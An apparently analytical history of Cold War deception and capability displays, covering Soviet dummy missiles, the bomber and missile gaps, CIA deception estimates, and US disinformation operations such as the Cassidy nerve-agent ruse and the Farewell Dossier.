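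Russian writers who discuss national spending usually describe Russia as the victim. Some regard Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative as classic reflexive control because they think it made the Soviet Union exhaust itself trying to match real or claimed American achievements. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, believed that American information weapons did more than any others to defeat the Soviet Union. Some Russians then began to wonder whether the idea of information warfare was another American trap, intended to make them invest in a field beyond their reach. The documents Podvig studied show no substantial addition to the Soviet military burden, which undermines the economic part of this story. But officials who believe the story have a reason to distrust the next American demonstration, whether or not the capability is real.

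### The dummy missiles

If Thomas's account is accurate, the Soviet Union once tried to make foreign scientists waste time and money copying a technology that led nowhere. In his account, Soviet authorities paraded fake intercontinental missiles with warheads that looked huge, to suggest that each missile carried several. They knew that foreign attachés would report the parade in detail and that Western arms manufacturers would study it. They also planted other false evidence for intelligence services to find.

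The method is plausible because parades were a very good place to plant a false missile in Western files. According to the National Security Archive, travel restrictions and heavy security meant that Western officials and travellers with handheld cameras photographed few weapons in the Soviet Union, but parade photographs frequently showed weapons.

But Thomas cites only one source for the operation, a 1999 article by Aleksei Baranov, "Parade of Fakes", in the newspaper *Moskovskii Komsomolets*. He cites no Soviet order and nothing from any Western laboratory that was deceived. King repeats the story but relies on a later book by Thomas and a British news report, so he does not independently confirm it.

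The Independent's *Moscow paraded dummy missiles* (1998) and AP's *Sham Missiles on Parade* (1998) both summarise an article in the Russian magazine *Vlast*. One of the magazine's authors, a missile engineer, said he had worked on a support to stop one of the fakes from bouncing on the stones of Red Square. His account is good evidence that some of the missiles were dummies, but much weaker evidence of why the government paraded them, which an engineer working on a support had no particular reason to know.

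*Vlast* also said that a dummy of the GR-1, a missile paraded in 1965, prompted the United States to build an anti-missile system worth billions of dollars. In Baranov's account, as Thomas reports it, the deception instead wasted the effort of scientists trying to copy Soviet technology. Both accounts could be true, but neither is evidence for the other.

The *Vlast* claim about the GR-1 also gets the order of events wrong, or at least oversimplifies it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Soviet designers intended the missile to put a warhead into low orbit to get past an anti-missile system that the United States was already about to deploy. Development began in 1961 and stopped in 1964, the year before the parade. The parade therefore can't have prompted the American system, although it might have helped the system's supporters get money. The dates are not entirely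 certain, because a table on the same FAS page suggests possible test flights and a cancellation in 1968.

It is also unclear how far the GR-1 misled Western governments. Air Power Australia calls the display part of a strategic deception effort and says that Western analysts were convinced the missile was in service. FAS says that open sources at the time confused the paraded missile with a different one that the Soviet Union was testing, but that it is unclear when American intelligence realised this. The Soviet Union was developing an orbital weapon using other rockets, so an observer who inferred such a programme from the parade would have been right that it existed but wrong about which missile it used.

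Another missile in the same parade, the RT-2, seemed to burn solid fuel, which allows a missile to stand loaded indefinitely. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had recently assured the public that the Soviet Union had no long-range solid-fuel missile. American radar had not detected any test flights, so some Western analysts called the display a hoax. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The RT-2 (8K98) intercontinental ballistic missile*, the missile was a prototype of a real weapon, which first flew successfully in February 1966 and entered service in December 1968. The analysts were right that it had not flown, but a defence ministry that acted on their conclusion would have underestimated a weapon less than four years from service.

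The GR-1 display was misleading, and the Soviet government must have known that it had stopped work on the missile. The only evidence that it meant the display to steer Western research is one newspaper article, and there is no evidence that any Western laboratory misdirected its research as a result. The operation may have happened, but it is a poor basis for a general theory of decoy displays.

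### Chinese writing on deception

Ralph Sawyer, a translator of classical Chinese military texts, surveyed the ideas about secrecy in those texts in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2020. The writers he quotes mostly want to learn the enemy's plans and hide their own. The *Art of War* lists seven comparisons for a ruler to make before fighting, such as which side has better generals and better-trained troops. In the *Six Secret Teachings*, the danger of a leak is that "the enemy will make counter plans". A manual from the early eleventh century prescribes execution for anyone who learns the army's plans and talks about them outside.

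These writers also value false appearances. Li Quan, a Tang dynasty commentator, wrote that "one whose thoughts and visible expression differ will be victorious". He is describing a commander who hides his plans, though the line could be stretched to cover a parade of dummy missiles. When Sawyer mentions the expense of war, he means the huge cost to the states fighting it. According to the *Art of War*, this cost makes it inexcusable for a general not to employ spies. Sawyer does not describe any attempt to make the enemy overspend in peacetime.

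Ryan and Singer report that modern Chinese doctrine promotes feints, false signals and misinformation to keep adversaries uncertain about Chinese intentions, and that the air force and navy stress decoys and fake communications to mislead enemy commanders. Chinese commanders must draw up deception plans personally instead of leaving them to specialist staff.

Recent Chinese military writing also covers deceiving machines. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes "counter-AI warfare", a concept that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, set out in May 2025. Its targets are the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Troops would change how vehicles look to radar and heat sensors, feed corrupted examples into the enemy's systems, and flood the battlefield with electronic noise to tie up scarce computing capacity. In one exercise,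 a commander used decoy guns and imitation troop signals to fool the other side's AI-assisted targeting. The opposing force revealed its positions by firing at the decoys and lost more than half its fire units. These methods waste ammunition and computing power in battle rather than research funding.

Chinese planners may have thought about foreign budgets without this being widely known abroad. Mahnken notes that some Chinese doctrinal works are sold in bookshops, but the American government does not translate and distribute them as it did Soviet ones, so often only analysts who read Mandarin discuss them. Chinese practice suggests an interest in how foreign governments respond to displays, although not in making them spend more. Mahnken thinks China revealed its DF-21D anti-ship missile gradually to create doubt among its adversaries, and slowly enough to avoid provoking a concerted Western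 response. If he is right, China wanted its rivals to be nervous but not to spend, whereas a decoy display is meant to make rivals spend.

### Whether a rich rival can absorb the cost

Mahnken doubts that the Cold War approach would work on China. The Soviet economy was a fraction the size of the American one, so the United States could start and win competitions that cost it more than they cost the Soviet Union. He argues that competitions with China have to cost the United States less than they cost China, perhaps much less.

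A decoy display can meet this condition, since a fake usually costs far less than the response to it. But a favorable cost ratio doesn't guarantee much harm to the rival. In the earlier budget example, a ministry that wrongly believes in capability A cuts its spending on the real threat, B, from about 96 units to 61. A rich ministry could restore that spending without discovering the trick by raising its total budget from 100 units to about 158. A fast-growing economy could manage this increase over some years, but the Soviet Union of the 1980s would have found it much harder.

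A decoy aimed at a rich state would have to waste something that money cannot replace quickly. Mahnken counts people and technology among the resources that limit a competitor, and treats delay itself as a loss. Experienced missile designers take decades to train, and a team that spends eight years on a false problem cannot get the time back. A rich state can reduce this loss by having several teams work on different problems at once.

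Most of Mahnken's suggestions on China depend on diverting its spending rather than exhausting it. If Chinese leaders worried more about targets deep inside the country, they might spend more on territorial defence and less on forces for use beyond their borders. If they worried about the survival of their nuclear weapons, they might take money from conventional forces. The United States would gain from either change even though China could afford it. But Mahnken would have the United States raise these worries by demonstrating a real ability to strike such targets, so the displays would not be decoys.

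A rich state is more likely to get something useful out of a research dead end because it can afford to continue the work. The United States is rich, has a large research budget, and faces rivals who stage capability displays. Mahnken wants Americans to study Chinese and Russian disclosures closely, partly so that they and their allies do not divert limited resources to countering exaggerated threats.

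## Declassified estimates of the bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build several times as many long-range bombers as it did, and a few years later they made a worse mistake about its missiles. Politicians and newspapers called these mistakes the bomber gap and the missile gap. Many of the secret estimates are now public, so historians can follow each forecast from the first sightings to the final correction. Based on these papers, a decoy display seems to have contributed much less to the bomber gap than is commonly believed.

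### How many Bisons flew over Moscow

According to MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*, a company blog post, Western observers counted roughly 28 Bisons on 3 July 1955 because the same few aircraft kept circling back, and the CIA used that count to project 800 by 1960. The post gives actual production as about 93, consistent with the CIA's figure of fewer than 100.

The figure of 28 Bisons comes from books. In a 1983 chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that American air attachés reported ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. He cites a book by Lawrence Freedman. The CIA's history cites a later edition of the same book but describes ten aircraft that looked like at least twenty. Other accounts differ further. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives "some thirty" Bisons. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber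 Gap* (2012), Michael Krepon describes ten Bisons and Bears (a second type of heavy bomber) making six passes, which observers took for 60 aircraft.

The record closest to the event gives a lower number than any of these. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) for 4 July, the day after the show, listed 12 Bisons, 7 Bears and 54 Badgers, which were medium bombers, and added that the new types had not appeared in larger numbers than at the rehearsals. The Soviet air force did not need to fly any planes in circles to show 12 Bisons, because photographs had established by early May that at least 13 existed.

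The bulletin was a quick report on a show under heavy cloud, and the attachés may have sent a higher count later. But Kaplan notes that intelligence analysts speculated years afterwards that the same planes had passed twice, and that nobody has confirmed this. If the bulletin's count is right, the best-known decoy display of the Cold War was fairly accurate.

The alarm also began earlier than in the popular story, when Western observers saw Bisons at rehearsals for the 1955 May Day flypast. The CIA history attributes the alarm to the bombers' sudden appearance at the display itself, but bad weather cancelled that flypast, according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council. Kaplan describes a rehearsal of at least 12 Bisons in April 1954, which is probably a year too early, since the CIA's *May Day Parade* (1954) records a single heavy jet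 bomber in that year's flypast.

In January 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 800 heavy bombers in operational units by mid-1960, made up of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. Army intelligence disagreed. The estimate was not derived from the 28 aircraft at the July 1955 air show. On 26 April 1956, observers had seen at least 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. Kaplan says that the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons alone.

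### From ten aircraft to several hundred

*May Day* (1955), a briefing of 27 April for the National Security Council, records the first steps of the calculation. The agencies had expected mass production of the Bison bomber to begin in the third quarter of 1955, with 50 in service by mid-1957. Then observers at the May Day rehearsals saw ten at once, and the Air Force reasoned as follows.

1. Some bombers are always under repair or otherwise unavailable, so ten in the air meant at least 17 in existence.
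2. For 17 to exist by April 1955, production must have started in August 1954, about a year earlier than the agencies had thought.
3. Production would speed up as the factory gained experience, so there would be 55 Bisons by the end of 1955.
4. By the end of 1957 the factory would reach a peak of 13 a month, and the total would be 247.

The briefing went no further than 1957, but at 13 aircraft a month the factory would add another 390 by mid-1960, for a total of nearly 640. A sighting of ten aircraft was therefore enough to produce a projection close to the Air Force's highest forecasts.

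The counting rule in the first step works for an ordinary day at an air base but poorly for a parade, because a government that wants to impress foreigners will fly every available aircraft. CIA economists later argued that the Soviets must have been flying every Bison they had, not half of them as the Air Force assumed.

The estimated production rate was based on what analysts knew about one factory, the Fili plant in Moscow. Kaplan explains that they took its floor space from German reconnaissance photographs of the Second World War, and that attachés reported any new buildings. The Air Force then calculated how many bombers an efficient manager could build in that space with two shifts of workers. It applied a "learning curve", a rule from American aircraft companies for how fast output grows with practice, and assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant once production at the first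 had peaked. These estimates of capacity became the forecast of actual production.

That leap depended on a belief about Soviet intentions. American targeting studies had concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy the important targets in the United States. Analysts assumed that it intended to do this, so when their factory calculations produced a figure of about 500, it looked right to them. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, an American consensus formed in mid-1946 that Soviet leaders believed conflict with the West was unavoidable. Few people in the agencies were inclined to doubt that such leaders would want the bombers.

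According to the CIA history, American agencies also expected the Soviet Union to progress through bomber types much as the United States had, from the B-29 through the B-36 to the B-52, and to end by mass-producing heavy jets. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging, meaning that analysts assumed the other side shared their preferences. The Soviet air force had little experience of long-range bombing and had concentrated on fighters and shorter-range bombers. In May 1955 the US Air Force compared the Bison programme with its own B-52 programme and concluded that the Soviet one was running "a good bit ahead of ours".

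A group of CIA economists under Ed Proctor found the error in the estimated production rate. The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but it could study what they cost, and that gave Proctor's group access to the bomber data. The economists knew from other Soviet industries how to read factory markings. In photographs of Bisons they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant was therefore building the aircraft in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. Halving the batch size roughly halved the forecast. It also meant the plant was not working at full capacity, so a second plant was unlikely. The Air Force replied that the sample of photographs was too small.

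The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. According to *Metz, France*, a history page on a museum's website, the first missions photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. By November the CIA was circulating new production figures without revealing their source. Better evidence had lowered the estimate of how many Bisons existed but barely changed the forecast, which in January 1957 was 500 by mid-1960.

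### The paper on Soviet hoaxes

American intelligence officers asked at the time whether Moscow was fooling them. A scientific panel under James Killian, an adviser to President Eisenhower, had urged the government to look for better ways of discovering hoaxes. In response, the CIA produced *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*, a top-secret estimate dated 28 May 1957. The agencies distinguished concealment, which keeps an opponent ignorant, from deception, which leads him into error. They listed an overestimate of Soviet strength among the errors Moscow might want to cause, because the United States might then strain its economy to build forces it didn't need, or become too cautious and accept avoidable setbacks.

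They then tested five of their own estimates. For each, they identified the evidence that could not be false, assumed that everything else was a Soviet fabrication, and weighed the cost of fabricating it against what Moscow would gain. Modern methods for detecting deception still compare rival explanations this way.

The agencies thought it unlikely that the Soviets had exaggerated how many bombers they had in 1956, mainly because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to make the number look bigger. Some of the latest evidence had lowered the American count, and Moscow could easily have withheld or altered much of it. Later evidence fits this judgment. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) lists just 10 Bisons and 9 Bears, far fewer than observers had seen in the air a year before. A government trying to exaggerate its bomber force would be unlikely to let the number on display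 fall.

The agencies were less sure about the forecast for 1960. They thought the most feasible hoax would be to run a small bomber programme at a leisurely pace so that Americans would expect a large force later. They considered this unlikely but could not disprove it. They reasoned in general terms that Moscow needed a powerful intercontinental force, would have to rely on bombers for some years, and so would build them. Direct evidence about future Soviet strength, they wrote, was "so slight as to exert little influence upon our judgment". A display could hardly have produced a forecast that used so little evidence. The estimators were defending their own work, and the April 1955 briefing shows that a sighting could change the numbers early on. By 1957, though, the forecast no longer depended on anything the Soviets had flown over Moscow.

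The agencies came close to identifying the fault in their estimates. They wrote that a successful hoax usually depends on what the victim is already inclined to believe, which is also the central idea of reflexive control. They admitted that they could not rule out "self-deception" in the case of bombers, and gave the hypothetical example that the heavy bomber programme was cover for progress in missiles.

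### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik. Both achievements were real. According to Kaplan, they ended the dispute over bombers, because the Air Force could accept that the Soviets were not building a huge bomber fleet and argue that they had chosen missiles instead. In November 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Kaplan finds no solid evidence for this estimate. He says Air Force Intelligence essentially changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

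Bird and Bird date the start of misleading Soviet statements about ICBMs to January 1957. The boldest came on 5 February 1959, when Khrushchev said that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret history by two CIA analysts, report that a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. But the forecast of 500 predated Khrushchev's claim by more than a year, and official forecasts mostly fell in the two years after it.

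Estimates of the Soviet missile force came down because there were so few tests. By August 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff must be missing many more. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so a country about to deploy hundreds would have fired more than six. An intelligence committee searched and found nothing to support him. Lanphier was right that a large deployment would require more tests, but there were few tests because no such deployment was coming. A panel of outside experts that advised Dulles had expected a total of 30 to 40 tests by July 1959. When it met in August 1959 the total was 25, and it concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not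 a crash effort.

The agencies still forecast a large force and disagreed openly about its size. The table gives their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs deployed by mid-1963, as Parkinson and Potter report them.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
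| Launchers that existed in mid-1963 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

The errors were larger for nearer dates. In February 1960 the majority expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was 4. In June 1961 the Air Force still estimated the current force at 120 or more.

Each service's estimates of the Soviet missile force favored its own budget. A large Soviet force meant many targets and a threat to American bomber bases, both arguments for more Air Force bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money, so low estimates helped them. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took their figures seriously, partly because their budget motive was obvious. This suspicion of bias led the CIA away from the more accurate figures.

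Outside government, the debate relied on the worst figures. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, who worked mainly for the Air Force, checked their conclusions about the danger to American bombers by assuming that the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which they thought was a generous test. They did not know that other agencies were predicting 50. The actual number in 1960 and 1961 was 4.

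### How photographs ended the argument

To disprove the missile gap, the CIA had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. The U-2 had photographed the main ICBM test site in August 1957, but it never covered all the places where the Soviets might have put launchers. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviets complained and partly in the hope of an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, which ended the flights over Soviet territory.

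The same gap in coverage allowed the Air Force to explain away every failure to find a missile. It kept a list of suspected launch sites. In spring 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 possible locations, confirmed only the test range, and rated four others as possible. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, told audiences that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs showing no missiles could not disprove.

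Comparisons with the United States had misled CIA analysts about Soviet bombers, but were more useful for missiles. The analysts asked American contractors what deploying missiles required, and calculated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Work on that scale should have left traces everywhere, but they found hardly any. The argument was good, but Dulles could not settle the question with it because the analysts still could not see most of the Soviet Union.

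Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, returned its first film in August 1960. That mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In December a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, said in a report of 16 May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous missile programme when it was practically nonexistent.

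The reason was largely technical. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon. Its fuel had to stay extremely cold, so crews could not keep the missile loaded for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities. The Soviets deployed it at only one location and waited for a better design. American analysts had seen the tests continue and, not knowing that Moscow had decided to limit deployment, reasonably concluded that the missile would be widely deployed.

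On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, disclosed the main finding in the *Washington Post*.

### What the United States bought

American factories built 744 B-52s before production ended in 1962. By 1967 the country also had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. It is much harder to say how many of these the country built because of the two gaps.

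The bomber display probably helped people who already wanted more American bombers. Krepon traces the pressure back to 1948, when a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought wise. He says the campaign for higher production intensified after the 1955 air show. In 1956 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on air power. General Curtis LeMay testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on. Eisenhower resisted. U-2 photographs of empty bases allowed the White House to turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s, but they were so secret that he could not show them to his critics.

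Bird and Bird say that the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Most of that reaction was to real Soviet progress. They list the success of the tests among the causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence and biased analysis. Kaplan gives most of the weight to the Air Force's interests and to a belief in Soviet aggression that hardly anyone questioned. He also shows how useful the gap was to Democrats before the 1960 election. Symington heard mostly Air Force figures, so he thought officials who denied the gap were fools or liars. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learning how analysts had reached the bomber estimates made him feel secure in resisting the missile estimates. When he left office in January 1961, he called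 the bomber gap a fiction.

The strongest evidence that the missiles were a misallocation comes from Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who bought most of them. In a 1967 speech he explained Minuteman and Polaris as a response to a buildup that the Soviet Union might have undertaken. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans, which is almost exactly the test for misallocation. But McNamara was describing a fear of what Soviet industry could do later, while Khrushchev's claims were about missiles he said he was already producing. The first Minuteman entered service in late 1962, a year after the intelligence agencies had abandoned the idea of a missile gap, and the government kept buying more. Khrushchev's boast may have helped to start the programme, but it can't explain the programme's final size.

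### What Moscow wanted

Nobody has produced a Soviet order to inflate the American budget through either the bomber gap or the missile gap. For the air shows, the surviving evidence suggests that Moscow wanted prestige. The CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955), a briefing written two weeks before the July display, describes a surprising new Soviet policy of seeking international publicity for aircraft design, with Soviet engineers promoting their work at a trade fair in Toronto. General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, led a delegation to the Soviet Union in 1956 and also thought his hosts were showing off. In *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, he told Eisenhower that Soviet leaders felt they were being "fairly open-handed" in what they showed. Twining was judging their mood, though, and hosts with something to hide would also want to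 seem generous.

Khrushchev's missile claims were deliberately false, which answers the first of the four questions. On the second, the timing suggests he wanted to frighten Western governments. He made his most specific claim in the winter of 1958–59, in the middle of a six-month ultimatum over Berlin, when he needed them to think resisting him was dangerous. Of the two benefits listed in the CIA's deception paper, he was seeking American caution. American spending on missiles would have defeated his purpose by replacing an imaginary Soviet lead with a real American one.

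NATO held together over Berlin, and Khrushchev's ultimatum lapsed. The United States was probably ahead in deployed ICBMs as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird, and certainly by 1961. The September 1961 estimate exposed the bluff as another Berlin crisis was nearing its peak, and Khrushchev faced that crisis without the missile advantage he had claimed for four years. The Soviet Union did not match the American number of ICBMs until about 1970.

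It is less certain that the Soviet Union was worse off financially. Khrushchev had relied on nuclear weapons partly so that he could cut the army, and Soviet defence spending stayed fairly stable under him. The leaders who removed him in 1964 expanded nuclear and conventional forces together. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the eventual ruin of the Soviet economy to that policy. The American missile lead gave the new leaders a reason to build missiles, but it does not explain the tanks and divisions, and they would surely have built some of the missiles anyway. At a minimum, they had to compete with an American force that Khrushchev's boasts had helped to justify.

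## False technical information passed to rival weapons designers

A spy can hand an engineer a formula or a drawing, which gives him much more to work with than a parade or speech. During the Cold War, American officials used double agents and controlled sales to pass misleading technical information to the Soviet Union. These operations were mostly secret, so they were not capability displays. But people who knew the operations have described plans to misdirect Soviet research, which is better evidence of intent than exists for the 1955 flypast. The operations also show what a rival may do when it believes false information.

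### A nerve agent that could not become a weapon

In 1959 the FBI decided to plant a false traitor on the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. It chose Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant with no training as a spy, and sent him to play volleyball at a YMCA near the White House, where a GRU officer also played. David Wise, the journalist who uncovered the case, told the story in C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), an interview about his book of the same name. After six months the officer invited Cassidy to dinner. Wise believes the Russians did not suspect a trap because Cassidy had not volunteered anything, so they thought they had found him themselves. Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for 21 years, in an operation the Joint Chiefs of Staff called Shocker.

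From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed nerve agents, chemical weapons that attack the nervous system. He handled its laboratory's files, so the GRU had good reason to think he could get the laboratory's secrets. Army scientists had developed a very lethal agent that they could not turn into a usable weapon, and the Joint Chiefs approved giving its formula to the GRU. Wise's sources told him the purpose was to make the Soviet Union spend time and money trying to copy it. This was a deliberate dead end in Mahnken's sense, whereas the MiG-25 case was unplanned.

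The Joint Chiefs had to approve every document that Cassidy handed over. According to Kirkus Reviews, a secret Pentagon committee weighed each item, true or false. Much of the material had to be genuine, because a double agent who gives away no real secrets soon loses his credibility. Wise said in the interview that Cassidy handed over 45,000 pages, but Penguin Random House's description of *Cassidy's Run* (2000) gives "more than 4,500", so one of the figures probably has a misplaced zero. Even the lower figure is a lot of material to give away to make one misleading formula believable.

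Wise had to rely heavily on interviews, about 450 with 200 people. The Army first told him it had no record of the case, then found the file and refused to release it. Some of his best sources were wary of discussing the deception. Cassidy's main Soviet handler, whom Wise traced to Moscow in 1993, still worked for the GRU and would not talk. The account of American intentions is plausible and fairly detailed, but it comes from people's memories. There is much less evidence of what Soviet laboratories did with the formula.

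Some people think the deception backfired. Penguin Random House says it "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. A *Booklist* review, reproduced by OverDrive, says that in Wise's view the Soviets possibly profited from the material when they developed Novichok, a later nerve agent. The authorities arrested the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov, whom Wise interviewed, for revealing Novichok's existence. But both claims of a link are tentative, and in the C-SPAN interview Wise described the deception and Novichok without saying that one led to the other.

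Soviet policy also makes the claim hard to assess. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the Soviet General Staff, as saying that the Soviet Union could not concede superiority in chemical weapons to the United States and matched all American means, including the agents. A country with that policy would probably have investigated a new American agent, so the formula may well have used up some chemists' time. But such a country would also have kept developing new agents without Cassidy's deception.

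The Soviet Union also ran a deception about chemical weapons, according to Zilinskas, and it led senior American officials to worry about Soviet superiority in them. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, expected the Soviet Union to use chemical weapons even if NATO did not. Danilevich said that Soviet planners regarded them as secondary and meant them only for retaliation. But he also put the Soviet arsenal at thousands of tons, so the Americans seem to have misjudged Soviet plans more than Soviet weapons. The United States resumed producing nerve agents in the 1980s, although Zilinskas does not attribute this to the deception.

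### False reports of an American germ-weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and let journalists watch. In April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

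American intelligence had meanwhile been falsely telling Moscow that the American germ weapons programme was continuing. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the story reached the Soviet government through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA, and through other channels. Garthoff noted that Soviet leaders stepped up their own germ weapons work in January 1973, at about the time they received the false reports.

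Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent about a decade on a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme and interviewed former Soviet scientists, called the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States". The phrase appears in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of their 2012 book. They are more cautious about its effect, saying it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme.

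Whether the deception could have influenced the Soviet decision depends on its timing. Zilinskas places the decision to build the new Soviet programme between 1969 and 1971, and says that a top-secret order followed in 1971. Reports that arrived around January 1973 could have helped enlarge the programme but not start it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas date the deception to the late 1960s, early enough to have influenced the decision. But the United States had a germ-weapons programme until November 1969, so a story that it was secretly continuing could have been decisive only in the short period between then and the Soviet decision.

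Soviet officials also had reasons of their own. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind as a result. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the party leadership, wanted it to catch up. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he cared little about germ weapons and saw them as a way to get money and influence. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

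General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ-weapons programme, needed a new argument for it. The programme dated from 1928, and some officers thought it ineffective and, given the growing Soviet nuclear force, unnecessary. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the expansion, none of which is American deception. They include this older programme, lobbying by scientists, the military's desire for any new Western technology and the good chance of keeping the work secret.

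A false American threat could still have helped both men. The scientists told the Politburo that the country had to respond to similar American efforts. Smirnov probably told sceptical generals that the Americans had only moved their programme into companies and universities, and Zilinskas thinks intelligence to this effect made them easier to persuade. Polyakov's reports would have supported Smirnov's argument.

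But Smirnov had other material. The GRU routinely exaggerated American military strength. In 1970, an American military journal published an article on weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. Two retired Soviet generals later cited Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970 as proof of American work on "genetic weapons". When a Soviet delegation toured former American germ-weapons buildings in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

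The false reports probably reinforced the Soviet expansion rather than caused it. They confirmed what many Soviet officials already believed, and those officials might have acted the same way without them. Historians can't settle how much difference the deception made because the relevant Soviet documents remain classified.

If the Americans hoped that Moscow would waste its money on germ weapons, they were relying on their own low opinion of those weapons, which they had given up partly because they saw no military use for them. But within a few years biologists had invented genetic engineering, and the Soviet programme set out to use it. According to Zilinskas's reconstruction, Soviet planners could have used the weapons against survivors of a nuclear war, and NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend themselves. Some of the work failed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet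 Union never completed a system for delivering germ weapons on its SS-18 missile. But it had developed several other weapons by the time President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, and the two researchers could not rule out that Russia had kept parts of it.

### Flawed designs for Soviet buyers

The third American operation began with a list of what the Soviet Union wanted to steal. In 1970 the KGB, the main Soviet security and intelligence service, had set up a directorate to collect Western technology. One of its officers, Vladimir Vetrov, volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and gave them about 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, described what followed in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article for the CIA's journal. By his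 account, the scheme was his idea.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the United States supply some of the items on the list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. He thought the plan would help the United States even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then have to doubt everything else they had stolen, including the genuine designs.

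Weiss says that altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. These were acts of sabotage, but the Pentagon also supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft, which is closer to a decoy because it could send designers in the wrong direction for years. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, a history for an association of former intelligence officers, says this information led Soviet scientists to waste time and money. Neither Oleson nor Weiss names a Soviet project that went wrong as a result.

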